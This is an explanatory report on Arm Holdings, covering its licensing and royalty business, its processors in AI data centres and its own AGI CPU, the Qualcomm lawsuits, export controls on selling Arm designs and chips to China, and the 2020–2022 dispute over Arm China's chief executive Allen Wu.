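# Arm Holdings: AI chips, export controls, Arm China and SoftBank

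## What Arm sells and what its processors do in AI data centres

Arm Holdings plc is a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other firms, which build them into chips. Acorn Computers, Apple and the chipmaker VLSI Technology set it up in 1990. Its head office is in Cambridge, its shares trade on Nasdaq in New York, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank owns most of them. According to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to 31 March 2026, more than 99% of the smartphones sold that year contained its processors, and its customers had by then shipped over 350 billion Arm-based chips. Those customers include Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and Qualcomm, as well as Intel and AMD, which also sell processors that compete with Arm-based ones. For most of its history Arm sold no finished chips, but in March 2026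 it announced one for data centres, the Arm AGI CPU, and became a rival of some of its customers.

### From a design to a working server

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's software. Its instruction set is the fixed list of commands it can execute, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programmers' tools turn software into the commands of one particular instruction set, so a program prepared for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD, will not run directly on an Arm chip until somebody prepares it again and tests the result. Much of Arm's commercial strength comes from the difficulty of moving software between instruction sets. A competitor may well design a faster processor, but it cannot easily move over the software that more than 22 million developers, by Arm's count, write for Arm machines.

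An instruction set is a specification, and someone has to design the circuits that carry it out. A core is one complete processing unit built from such circuits, and a server CPU contains dozens of cores or more. Under a core licence, Arm supplies a finished core design and the customer places copies of it in a chip. Arm's core designs for servers are called Neoverse; the V series is designed for the highest performance and the N series for efficiency. An architecture licence gives the customer only the right to design its own core that runs Arm's instruction set. Few companies have the engineers for this. Those that do gain control over the design and usually pay Arm a lower royalty, since Arm has done less of the work.

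Besides cores, a chip needs nearby shared memory, controllers for the main memory, and wiring that lets the cores exchange data. Arm also sells cores and these parts already joined together, as a compute subsystem (CSS). A customer can take a subsystem as RTL, which is code describing how the circuits behave, and work out the physical layout itself. Or it can take a GDSII file, the finished layout that a factory works from. In both cases the customer adds the parts specific to its product and sends the design to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The chips then go onto circuit boards, and the boards into servers. Arm owns no foundry, and under this model the customer pays for manufacturing and bears the risk that the chips do not sell.

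Arm charges customers a licence fee for access to its designs, and later a royalty on every chip they ship. Large customers increasingly sign multi-year contracts, called Total Access, that cover a broad range of designs. At the end of March 2026, 56 of these contracts were in force, and more than half of Arm's thirty largest customers had one. Flexible Access, meant for smaller firms and early experiments, had 329 customers.

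Arm (2026) reported in its May letter to shareholders that this business brought in $4,920 million in fiscal 2026, the year to 31 March 2026. Royalties made up 53% of it. The two kinds of income have followed different patterns in the quarters since the start of the calendar year.

| Period | Licences and other ($m) | Royalties ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 (April 2025 – March 2026) | 2,307 | 2,613 | 4,920 |
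| January – March 2026 | 819 | 671 | 1,490 |
| April – June 2026 | 574 | 715 | 1,289 |
| July – September 2026 | 773 | 670 | 1,443 |

Arm's licence income fluctuates because of how the company accounts for it. Arm books the fee for a specific design when it delivers the design or when the licence term begins, whichever is later, so one big contract can lift a single quarter. It spreads income over the licence term only for contracts that promise an open-ended supply of future designs. Arm also counts minimum royalties that a customer commits to in advance as licence income, so the reported split between licence and royalty income is not exact.

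Arm's revenue rose 27% year on year in the latest quarter, with most of the gain coming from licensing deals (Hsiao, 2026, *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*). Licence income grew 50%, but annualized contract value, Arm's own smoothed measure of licensing, rose 12% and is probably a better guide to the underlying trend. Royalties grew only 8% to $670 million, below the $720.8 million analysts had expected (羅, 2026, *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*). High memory prices had hurt the smartphone market, which provides much of Arm's royalty income, but royalties from data centres doubled.

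### The CPU's work beside an accelerator

A good part of Arm's data-centre royalties comes from machines whose most expensive components are accelerators, not CPUs. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, are chips that perform enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, and companies use them to train and run AI models. They rely on a CPU beside them, which engineers call the host or head node, to run the operating system, open files and manage network connections.

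During training, the CPU reads data from storage, unpacks it, converts it into the numerical form the model takes as input, and assembles it into batches. It also starts each operation on the accelerators and saves copies of the partly trained model in case a machine fails. When the model is in service, the CPU receives users' requests and groups them to keep the accelerators busy. Its larger memory can also hold data that does not fit in the accelerators' memory, such as the stored intermediate results of a long conversation. If any of this work runs late, the accelerators sit idle, which is expensive.

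AI agents add a different sort of load. When a model fixes a bug in a program, the accelerator generates the text of a proposed change. A CPU then sets up an isolated copy of the program, applies the change, runs the tests and returns the results to the model as text for the accelerator to process. One task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. CPUs also handle agents' web searches, database queries and spreadsheets. Arm expects data centres to need more than four times today's CPU capacity per gigawatt of power as agents spread, and estimates that the resulting market will exceed $100 billion by 2030. Arm has a commercial interest in this forecast. Better evidence that the need is real comes from Nvidia, which earns most of its money from GPUs but has designed a standalone rack of 256 CPUs.

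### Nvidia's Grace and Vera

Grace, Nvidia's first server CPU, has 72 Neoverse V2 cores that Arm designed. A link called NVLink-C2C connects it to the GPU and carries up to 900 gigabytes a second. The link is coherent, which means that when one chip changes a value in memory, the hardware prevents the other from using an outdated copy. The GPU can therefore use data in the CPU's memory directly, and programmers don't have to copy it back and forth or keep track of which version is current.

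Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and 36 Grace chips, one for every two GPUs. Each Grace chip has 72 cores designed by Arm, for a total of 2,592 in the rack. Arm earns a royalty on each Grace chip. Nvidia designed the GPUs, which account for far more of the rack's price.

Vera, Grace's successor, has 88 cores of Nvidia's own design, called Olympus, which use Arm's instruction set but not its core designs. A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera chips therefore has 3,168 cores that run Arm software, none of them designed by Arm. Nvidia still owes Arm an architecture royalty for the instruction set, but this is normally lower than the royalty on cores Arm designed. Neither company publishes the rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much lower it is here. A higher price per chip or larger sales could make up the difference. In its July letter to shareholders, Arm (2026) announced that Vera had entered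 full production and counted it among the Arm platform's successes, together with chips that use Arm's cores. That grouping makes sense for software, but it obscures the difference in royalties. The doubling of data-centre royalties so far mostly reflects the years before Vera.

### The cloud companies' own chips, and Arm's share

The other large buyers are the cloud companies, which now design their own server CPUs instead of buying all of them from Intel and AMD. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Graviton, Google has Axion and Microsoft has Cobalt. All three use Neoverse cores, so Arm earns the higher royalty on them. It earns even more when the customer takes a whole subsystem, as Microsoft did for Cobalt 200.

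These chips are now used in AI systems. Google's two newest accelerators, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for running models, both use Axion as their host processor, whereas earlier generations used x86 chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses tens of millions of Graviton cores alongside Amazon's Trainium accelerators, and Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of cores of Graviton5, the newest version, for AI agents. Arm's shipments of Neoverse cores have sped up accordingly, with the first billion taking six years and the next 500 million taking nine months.

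Arm's share of the data centre market depends on what is counted. In May the company claimed about 50% of "CPU compute", a measure of computing capacity, among the top hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026) reports that the November results instead gave a share of servers: 15% among top hyperscalers in calendar 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, with over 60% expected by the end of 2026. Both measures leave out smaller clouds, telephone companies, banks and the many firms that keep servers on their own premises, where x86 has long been the norm. Since servers stay in use for several years, a rise from 15% to 50% within a year can hardly describe all the machines in operation and must refer to new ones. The figures therefore support the claim that the biggest cloud companies now put Arm CPUs into about half or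 more of the servers they add, but not that half of the world's servers run on Arm.

Arm also cites the market researcher IDC, which reports that spending on Arm-based servers with accelerators has overtaken spending on x86 ones. That measure covers the whole market, but in dollars. If it includes the price of the GPUs, as spending on complete servers would, a single rack of Grace chips and GPUs adds a lot to the Arm total, even though Arm's part in the rack is small.

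### The Arm AGI CPU

Until 2026, a company that wanted Arm processors in its data centre had to design a chip, rent machines from a cloud company that had done so, or buy from one of a few chipmakers such as Nvidia. Arm now also offers a finished chip, the Arm AGI CPU. According to Arm's launch specifications, it has up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores and draws 300 watts, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. An air-cooled rack of 60 chips would hold 8,160 cores. Arm claims more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems and a saving of up to $10 billion in capital cost per gigawatt of data centre, but both figures are the company's internal estimates.

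Meta is the lead partner and co-developed the chip, and it has planned several generations of it with Arm. OpenAI and three accelerator makers, Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions, are using the chip as a head node alongside accelerators. SAP, the German business-software company, intends to run some of its databases and applications on the chip in its own data centres, and the European cloud provider Verda will use it to coordinate agents. Supermicro, Lenovo, Quanta and ASRock began taking orders for complete systems in the spring. By July the chip also had customers in China.

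Demand has exceeded supply from the start. At the launch, Arm reported about $1 billion of demand over fiscal 2027 and 2028, and by May it reported more than $2 billion. That month the chief executive, Rene Haas, acknowledged that supply became a problem beyond the first $1 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported, and the shares fell in early trading. In its July letter, Arm confirmed manufacturing capacity for only $1 billion. In November it was more confident of reaching up to $2 billion and was still adding capacity. It had purchase orders from several customers running through calendar 2027 but did not give their total value, and the "demand" in its earlier announcements may not have meant signed orders.

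Commercial shipments do not appear to have started by early December 2026. Arm wrote in July that it had delivered "initial product" to multiple customers, but in November it said the first commercial deliveries would come in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, which is January to March 2027. The units delivered earlier were probably for testing.

Arm's chips are expected to earn a much lower gross margin than its earlier business of licences and royalties. AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, a summary of the November call with investors, gives an expected margin of 30% to 40% for the first version, rising to 50% or more over time. Arm's gross margin across its whole business was 97.5% in fiscal 2026. A billion dollars of chip sales would therefore leave $300 million to $400 million before research and overheads, compared with about $975 million from a billion dollars of licences and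 royalties. Arm must also commit money to manufacturing capacity and stock in advance, and it depends on memory makers at a time of shortage. However, each sale brings in more revenue, because Arm collects the price of an entire processor instead of a small part of it. Its long-range forecast for the chip business is $15 billion, about three times the whole company's revenue in fiscal 2026.

### Competing with licensees

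Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia pay Arm for designs, and their own chips compete for the computing work that Arm's AGI CPU is meant to do. Licensees have to share their plans with Arm and depend on it for designs, fixes and support. If Arm also sells chips, they may worry that its sales team will benefit from what they have disclosed, or that its own product will get the best cores first. Arm warns in its annual report that customers who see a real or perceived conflict of interest might withhold their plans, demand better terms, move to another instruction set or go to court, and that regulators might scrutinise the company more closely. Losing even one large customer would hurt Arm, because its top five, which include Arm China and SoftBank, brought in about 57% of revenue in fiscal 2026.

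Management told investors in May that Arm had spoken to its partners beforehand, that more than 50 of them supported the move, and that it saw no evident conflict, according to the summary in Statementdog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. It argued that a finished chip brings more software to Arm and so helps everyone who builds on it. This argument has some merit, since a program that SAP adapts for the AGI CPU will also run on Graviton. The list of supporters is weaker evidence. It includes AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make chips or memory and gain from any new processor. A licensee also gives up little by stating its support while it has no other instruction set it could quickly move to.

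### The Qualcomm cases

Arm's conflict with Qualcomm, one of its big licensees, reached the courts well before the AGI CPU appeared. Qualcomm, the American maker of smartphone chips, holds an architecture licence. In 2021 it bought Nuvia, a start-up that was designing server cores under a separate architecture licence with higher royalties. Qualcomm continued to develop Nuvia's designs under its own licence. Arm argued that Nuvia's licence could not pass to a buyer without Arm's consent. It cancelled that licence and sued in federal court in Delaware in 2022, demanding that Qualcomm destroy the designs.

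Arm lost its lawsuit against Qualcomm. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the new chips, but could not agree on whether Nuvia had breached its licence. On 30 September 2025 Judge Maryellen Noreika decided that question against Arm too and refused a new trial. Arm said it would appeal.

In the next case, Qualcomm sued Arm, accusing it of violating the architecture licence by withholding software patches and verification tools, and of refusing to offer commercially reasonable terms for other technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. The tools are the Arm Compliance Kit, a set of tests that a licensee runs to check that a core it has designed executes Arm's instruction set correctly. A core that fails may run existing software incorrectly.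 A company that designs every circuit itself therefore still needs Arm's cooperation before it can sell the result with confidence, and the same presumably applies to Nvidia with Vera.

On 13 October 2026, after a five-day trial, a jury in Wilmington found that Arm had breached the licence agreement and interfered in Qualcomm's economic relationship with Meta (Law360, *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*). The jury rejected Qualcomm's four other claims (EconoTimes, *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2*, 2026) and set the damages at two dollars, and both companies declared victory.

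The sum is trivial, but the judge could still suspend Qualcomm's royalty payments for five years, Tom's Hardware reports, and Qualcomm is one of Arm's main customers. Diaz (2026), in *Qualcomm awarded $2 in battle against Arm*, also expects the two sides to return to court. The jury found that Arm wrongfully came between Qualcomm and Meta, which later became the first and lead partner for Arm's own chip, the AGI CPU. Qualcomm has since announced its own Arm-based data-centre processor, the Dragonfly C1000. The finding therefore bears on Arm's assurance that its chip business creates no evident conflict. Other licensees have reason to read the verdict closely, although it does not establish that Arm acted in order to sell its own chip.

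Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Qualcomm had also made antitrust complaints about Arm to the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and South Korea's Fair Trade Commission. Qualcomm argued that Arm had built its business on open access to its technology for more than twenty years and was now restricting that access to favour its own chips. Arm dismissed the complaint as a tactic in a commercial dispute. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Korean commission was investigating Arm's licensing practices and that its officials had visited Arm's Seoul offices.

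## How export controls limit the sale of Arm designs to China

Arm can license some of its designs to Chinese companies freely. Others need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled product or design to a given country or buyer. In Arm's Neoverse range, Chinese chip designers can get the N series but not the faster V series. Yet Arm has found Chinese customers for its AGI CPU, which is built from V-series cores.

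### How a rule on goods reaches a design

Arm delivers a core as computer files, and export law treats those files much like physical goods. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines "technology" as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and counts source code and engineering designs as information. That wording comes from the list's military schedule, but the rules for dual-use items (civilian products that also have military uses) are similar. The American equivalent, the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, covers software and technology as well as physical commodities. Arm therefore exports a controlled core if one of its engineers in Cambridge emails the circuit code to Shanghai.

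Arm publishes manuals describing its instruction set, and neither country generally controls published information. A Chinese company with an architecture licence can therefore design its own core without receiving a controlled core design from Arm. It still needs unpublished material, such as the compliance tests at issue in the Qualcomm case, and it is less clear whether export controls cover that material.

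### British origin and American reach

A design exported from Britain is subject to British law, and US law can apply as well. US law covers items that come from the United States and foreign items that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, normally 25% by value for China. For certain buyers and uses, it also covers items made abroad with specified American technology or software. Arm has large engineering teams in Texas and California and relies on chip-design software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, so its cores may well need American permission even though the company is British.

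The first big test of the controls came in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List. Organisations on the list may not receive items under US jurisdiction without a licence. The BBC obtained a memo in which Arm told its staff to stop work with Huawei because Arm's designs contained American technology. In October, after a review, Arm reversed course and announced that its v8 architecture and the next generation were of UK origin, and that it could go on supporting Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon.

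That conclusion concerned the architecture, meaning the instruction set and its specification, and left open the status of individual cores, several of which came from Arm's team in Texas. In 2020 the US government also extended its rules for Huawei to many foreign items made with American software or equipment, so a design's British origin offered less protection from the controls. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In March 2021 Arm said that its new v9 architecture fell outside US export regulations and that it had notified the US authorities of this view.

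### The threshold for a core

Entry 3E002, which has the same number on the US and UK export control lists, best fits Arm's server cores. Both governments took it from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export lists. The entry covers technology for developing or producing a processor core that handles at least 32 bits at a time and meets one of three further criteria. One is for cores with a kind of long vector register that Arm's server cores do not have, another is for signal processing, and the third is for cores designed to produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. Computers use floating-point numbers to represent decimals, and scientific simulations depend on them.

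An N-series core such as the N2 has two vector units, each 128 bits wide, so each unit works on two 64-bit numbers at once. Both can perform a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. If that step counts as one result, the core produces 2 × 2 = 4 results per cycle, which is at the limit but not over it, so the control doesn't apply. The V2 has four such units and produces eight, which is over the limit.

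This matches how Arm divides its range for China, but it is an inference. If a fused multiply-add counted as two results, the N2 would exceed the limit too. The entry also exempts technology for "multimedia extensions", which could arguably include vector units. Arm's annual report mentions thresholds for "HPC performance" (high-performance computing) and "advanced compute", but does not identify any control entry.

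The other candidates are the entries for whole computers, which use a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States adopted it through the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula is:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … , with one term for each processor.

R is the processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second, and a fused multiply-add counts as two operations here. W is a weight: 0.9 for vector processors with very long registers, like those in older supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). In 2021 the US government raised the limit for a complete computer to 70 WT.

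Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* lists the AGI CPU's clock speed as 3.7 GHz, or 3.7 billion cycles per second. Arm has not disclosed the floating-point speed of the chip's V3 cores, but if they match the V2, each would perform 16 operations per cycle. With 136 cores, the chip would reach 136 × 16 × 3.7 billion, or about 8.05 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives 2.4 WT. The same number of N-series cores at the same clock speed would reach 1.2 WT.

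Accelerators have a separate entry, 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the controls, rewrote it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The entry uses a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, using whichever length gives the highest result. Chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled, as are data-centre chips that score 1,600 or more and have enough performance per square millimetre.

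| Measure | N-series design | V-series design | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit results per core and cycle, with a fused multiply-add counted once | 4 | 8 | more than 4 |
| APP of a 136-core chip at 3.7 GHz | 1.2 WT | 2.4 WT | more than 70 WT |
| Total processing performance of the same chip (estimate) | 260–520 | 520–1,030 | 1,600 or 4,800, depending on density |

Only the first measure separates the two series. Both chips are far below the limit for computers, and they are also below the lowest level on the accelerator measure, on which Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. A V-series core can therefore be too advanced to license to a Chinese designer even though a processor containing many of these cores can still be sold.

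### Who decides, and what happened to Alibaba

In Britain the Export Control Joint Unit issues the licences, according to the UK government's *NTE 2025/06* (2025). In the United States BIS decides, after consulting the departments of Defense, State and Energy. A core under both jurisdictions needs both approvals. A buyer on the Entity List may need a US licence even for items far below any performance threshold.

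In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in December 2022 that the Chinese internet company Alibaba could not buy Arm's V-series designs because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the export. Official statistics on refused licences would not include a case like this, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

Arm still says that licences for processors above the export-control thresholds are difficult to obtain. The licence requirement also applies to certain other countries that the US government suspects of passing technology to China. However, Arm reported for fiscal 2026 that its inability to sell these processors into China had not materially affected its business so far. It met demand there by licensing cores below the thresholds.

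The control has cost Arm little, which makes the policy easier to defend. But the loss may be small because Chinese customers found the permitted cores good enough, in which case the control achieved little. Revenue figures alone are not enough to tell whether this is the reason.

### Server chips that China already builds on Arm

Alibaba's Yitian 710, announced in 2021, shows how much a designer can do with the cores that export controls permit. It has 128 N2 cores and about 60 billion transistors, and TSMC made it on a 5-nanometre process. Alibaba used it in its own cloud, much as Amazon does with Graviton.

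Huawei instead relies on an architecture licence, which lets it design its own cores. Its 2019 Kunpeng 920 has up to 64 of them, and a threshold for Arm's core designs does not affect such a chip. Losing TSMC as a manufacturer harmed Huawei far more. It then turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, whose processes are less advanced. Huawei nevertheless announced in September 2025 a Kunpeng 950 with up to 192 cores, planned for late 2026.

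Phytium, a company in Tianjin, also designs its own cores for Arm's instruction set, and Chinese supercomputers have used its processors. In April 2021 the Commerce Department put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List for work that supported the Chinese military. Governments worry about fast CPUs such as Phytium's because weapons designers use large simulations to study nuclear explosions and hypersonic flight.

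### Ways around the core threshold

The simplest way is to use more of the weaker cores. By the calculation above, two N-series cores do the floating-point work of one V-series core at the same clock speed, and entry 3E002 sets no limit on how many cores a chip contains. But extra cores take up silicon and power, and some programs cannot divide their work among cores, so they still finish sooner on one fast core.

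Substitution is even easier for AI, because CPUs working alongside accelerators need little of the 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that the threshold measures. That arithmetic matters far more for simulating weapons than for running an AI agent that edits spreadsheets. Chinese designers still lose some speed, because V-series cores are also faster at the work CPUs do alongside accelerators.

A second way is to use RISC-V, an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and that anyone may use without a licence fee. Its specifications are public, so export law can do little to restrict them, and the organisation that maintains them moved to Switzerland in 2020. Alibaba launched a RISC-V core for servers, the XuanTie C930, in March 2025. In July 2025, Nvidia said it would bring CUDA, the software its GPUs depend on, to machines with RISC-V host processors. However,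 a company using RISC-V still needs a fast core design, and much server software still needs adapting and testing. RISC-V would therefore help Chinese designers more if Arm licences were banned than it does under today's limit on V cores, because they can still get N cores whose software already works.

Chinese companies can also keep using the Arm designs they already have. Governments can prohibit further deliveries and support, but they cannot take back design files or engineers' knowledge of them. Huawei has kept developing cores for Arm's instruction set through years of sanctions. But a company that misses later designs and corrections falls behind, so the effect of a ban would grow over time.

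This permanence is the best argument for controlling V-series designs. A customer that receives the code of an advanced core can study it and may apply the lessons to its own cores, including RISC-V ones. It would learn much less from finished processors, and the seller could later cut off supply. The controls also seem to cost Arm little, since it reports no material loss.

But China already has capable core designers, and every refusal gives them a larger home market. Chinese companies can also buy server processors from Intel and AMD, some of which have more floating-point power than the AGI CPU. The threshold probably slows a Chinese designer that wants the best core quickly, but China can still get fast CPUs.

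Controls on accelerators and manufacturing matter much more for AI than controls on Arm's designs. Accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic of training a model, and the rules keep many of the best ones out of China. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips of any kind SMIC can produce, so making Kunpeng processors leaves it fewer wafers for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Even with a full set of V-series designs, a Chinese company without access to TSMC would have to build them on an older process and lose part of their advantage.

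### The AGI CPU in China

Arm intended to sell its own chip in China from the start. In *UK chip giant Arm to sell its first in-house chip in China*, Ma (2026) quotes the chief executive, Rene Haas, as expecting demand there to be "just as strong" as elsewhere. Haas also said the chip was eligible for sale in China, but at the end of March Arm could not name a customer.

In early June Arm named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a customer, and in July Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026) mentioned several new customers in the United States and China. By September Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026) had identified the first two Chinese customers as Lenovo and Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business. Lenovo also builds complete servers around the chip for other companies, so some of the chips it buys may end up outside China.

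Arm has not announced an export licence for these sales, and Haas's word "eligible" suggests that the company believes it does not need one. Tom's Hardware also concludes that the chip complies with current controls, because selling a finished product does not transfer a design and is therefore subject to different limits. The estimates in the table support this conclusion. However, neither Arm nor BIS has published a formal classification. The chips will also presumably ship from Taiwan, which has its own export rules and added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

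A chip that ByteDance can buy without a licence may still need one for other buyers or uses. Entity List companies such as Huawei and Phytium would need a licence to buy it, and US rules also restrict sales for military purposes and for large supercomputers. Tom's Hardware raises the supercomputer restriction because Arm and the server maker Supermicro have developed a liquid-cooled system that holds 336 of the chips.

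US export rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching that performance would take roughly 12,400 AGI CPUs at 8.05 teraflops each, or 37 of the Supermicro systems. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build a useful scientific computer well below the limit. It could do the same with processors from Intel or AMD, so Arm's chip mainly gives it another choice of supplier.

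The US government could write a new rule for CPUs. Haas argued in June that this would be hard because the authorities "would have to limit everything", according to The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. Arm has a commercial interest in this view, but the history of computer controls partly supports it. In 2006 the United States set the APP limit for a computer at 0.75 WT. A single AGI CPU would reach about three times that limit, and regulators have had to raise it repeatedly as ordinary machines improved.

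An export rule would not have to cover all CPUs. It could single out server chips by core count or memory bandwidth and exempt laptops, or it could restrict particular buyers, as the Entity List already does. Targeting AI agents would be harder because banks, shops and hospitals run on the same server CPUs, so a broad ban would also restrict a lot of harmless computing.

### Foundry checks, subsidiaries and remote access

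Newer American rules affect Arm's Chinese licensees more than Arm. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required foundries to presume that a chip made on a process of roughly 16 nanometres or finer is a controlled accelerator. A foundry can set the presumption aside if the designer has trusted status, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

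The Yitian 710 has twice that number. If Alibaba took a similar new design to TSMC today, TSMC would have to start by presuming it was an accelerator, even though it would be a CPU with cores that Arm may license freely. This check may restrict big Chinese server chips more than the threshold on V cores does. Arm should have less trouble with the AGI CPU, because Arm is British, its parent is Japanese, and the rule treats designers from both countries favourably.

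In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by companies on the list. That November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. When the rule applies, a supplier such as Arm must check who owns a Chinese customer, because a chip start-up that is not on the list could still be restricted through its shareholders. The rule does not change the export-control status of any Arm design.

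In the latest measure, announced in November 2026, the US will require data centres anywhere in the world to have a licence to supply large volumes of computing from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports. The rule targets AI chips, and an AGI CPU on its own appears to fall well short of that class. But Arm would still collect fewer royalties if Chinese companies rented fewer Nvidia machines with Grace or Vera processors abroad and nobody else took their place.

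## Who controls Arm China, and the dispute over Allen Wu

Export controls determine which of Arm's designs may go to China. Arm rarely licenses the permitted designs there directly, and instead works through Arm Technology (China) Co. Limited, usually called Arm China, a joint venture registered in Shenzhen. Arm gave up majority ownership of the company in 2018 and the rest of its direct stake in 2022. Between those two changes, Arm China's chief executive, Allen Wu, stayed in charge for almost two years after the board voted to dismiss him.

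### The 2018 joint venture

In June 2018 SoftBank announced that Arm would sell 51% of its Chinese subsidiary for $775.2 million, valuing the whole business at about $1.5 billion. The buyers were a mostly Chinese group led by HOPU, a private-equity firm. Press reports also named China's state-owned Silk Road Fund and Temasek, Singapore's state investor, as buyers. SoftBank expected the joint venture to expand Arm's opportunities in China, where the government wanted companies to rely less on foreign chip technology. Allen Wu, who already ran Arm's Chinese business, became chairman and chief executive.

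The joint venture's main asset is its intellectual property licence agreement with Arm. The agreement gives Arm China exclusive rights to sublicense certain Arm designs to customers in China, according to Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025). A Chinese chip designer that wants one of these cores therefore signs with Arm China and pays it the licence fee. The designer also pays Arm China royalties when its chips ship, and Arm receives a share. Arm China also took over a large part of the contracts that Arm's old subsidiary had signed before 2018. Arm had to share the income from the remaining contracts with Arm China.

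Arm relies on Arm China's own figures to know how much the joint venture owes it, although it has the right to audit them. Arm also paid the joint venture $63 million in fiscal 2026, mostly for staff.

### Why a board vote was not enough

Every Chinese company has a legal representative, one person named in the public company register whose signature can bind the company. It also has an official seal, or chop, registered with the police. Banks, courts and government offices treat a document stamped with the chop as the company's own act, and they may refuse one without it. A signature from someone who merely claims to have been appointed by the board carries much less weight.

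Wu was the legal representative and also held the seal and the business licence. A board's decision to dismiss such a person may be valid under company law, but outsiders will keep dealing with the person named in the register, so the board needs to change the entry. Registration offices usually expected the application to carry the company's seal. To replace a missing seal, the company had to apply to the police with papers from its registered legal representative. Suing for the seal's return was also awkward, because a company normally stamps the documents it files to start a lawsuit.

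Whoever held both positions could therefore keep paying salaries, signing contracts and hiring lawyers in the company's name. The board's remaining options were to persuade the registration office, win in court or pay the chief executive to leave.

### The dispute from June 2020 to April 2022

Arm China's board voted 7–1 on 4 June 2020 to remove Wu. Six days later, Arm and HOPU announced the decision. They said that complaints from current and former employees had led to an investigation, which found undisclosed conflicts of interest and breaches of the company's rules. They named Ken Phua and Phil Tang as interim chief executives.

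Bloomberg reported that the main accusation against Wu was that he had offered Arm China's customers discounts on Arm technology if they invested in Alphatecture, an investment firm he had set up. If true, this was a serious conflict of interest, because the discounts would have cost Arm and the other shareholders money while benefiting Wu's firm. Wu denied wrongdoing. Arm and HOPU, a Chinese investor with a large stake in the joint venture, did not publish the investigation, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. But HOPU had no obvious reason to invent a charge that would disrupt the venture.

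Arm China replied on its own social-media accounts that it was an independent company under Chinese law, that Wu remained chairman and chief executive, and that it was operating normally. In July it published an open letter, reportedly signed by about 200 employees, asking the Chinese government to protect the company. Arm accused Wu of spreading false information, frightening staff and obstructing contact between Arm and its Chinese customers. The Financial Times later reported that Wu had hired security guards who kept the board's representatives out of the offices.

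The letter presented the dispute as a defence of Chinese technology against a foreign owner. The shareholdings didn't support this account well, since Arm, with a little over 48% of the shares, and HOPU, a Chinese shareholder with about 35%, both wanted Wu out. Wu's argument was stronger politically, because the Trump administration had just tightened its restrictions on Huawei. Officials in Shenzhen had good reason to hesitate before helping a British company with a Japanese owner replace the head of a local chip firm.

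Other Chinese parties owned the remaining 17% or so, and press reports linked part of this block to Wu. These shares could not outvote Arm and HOPU, but Chinese law allows a shareholder to ask a court to annul a board resolution if the board broke the law or the company's articles in adopting it. Investment vehicles linked to Wu brought such cases, and while they were pending, Wu could maintain that his dismissal was not final.

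For almost two years, two groups claimed to lead Arm China. Wu's side had the offices, bank accounts and staff. Arm did not cut off the joint venture. Doing so would have stopped Arm's income from China and left Chinese customers without support. It was also a bad time for an open break, because SoftBank was trying to sell Arm to Nvidia and needed Beijing's approval.

The deadlock ended in late April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, Liu Renchen. The board had voted unanimously to make Liu and Eric Chen joint chief executives, EqualOcean reports, and SoftBank declared the governance problem resolved. National rules in force since 1 March may have helped. Under them, the incoming legal representative signs the application to change the register, so the board no longer needed anything from Wu. But the rules did not oblige officials to accept the application,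 and the board had probably lacked the local government's consent until then.

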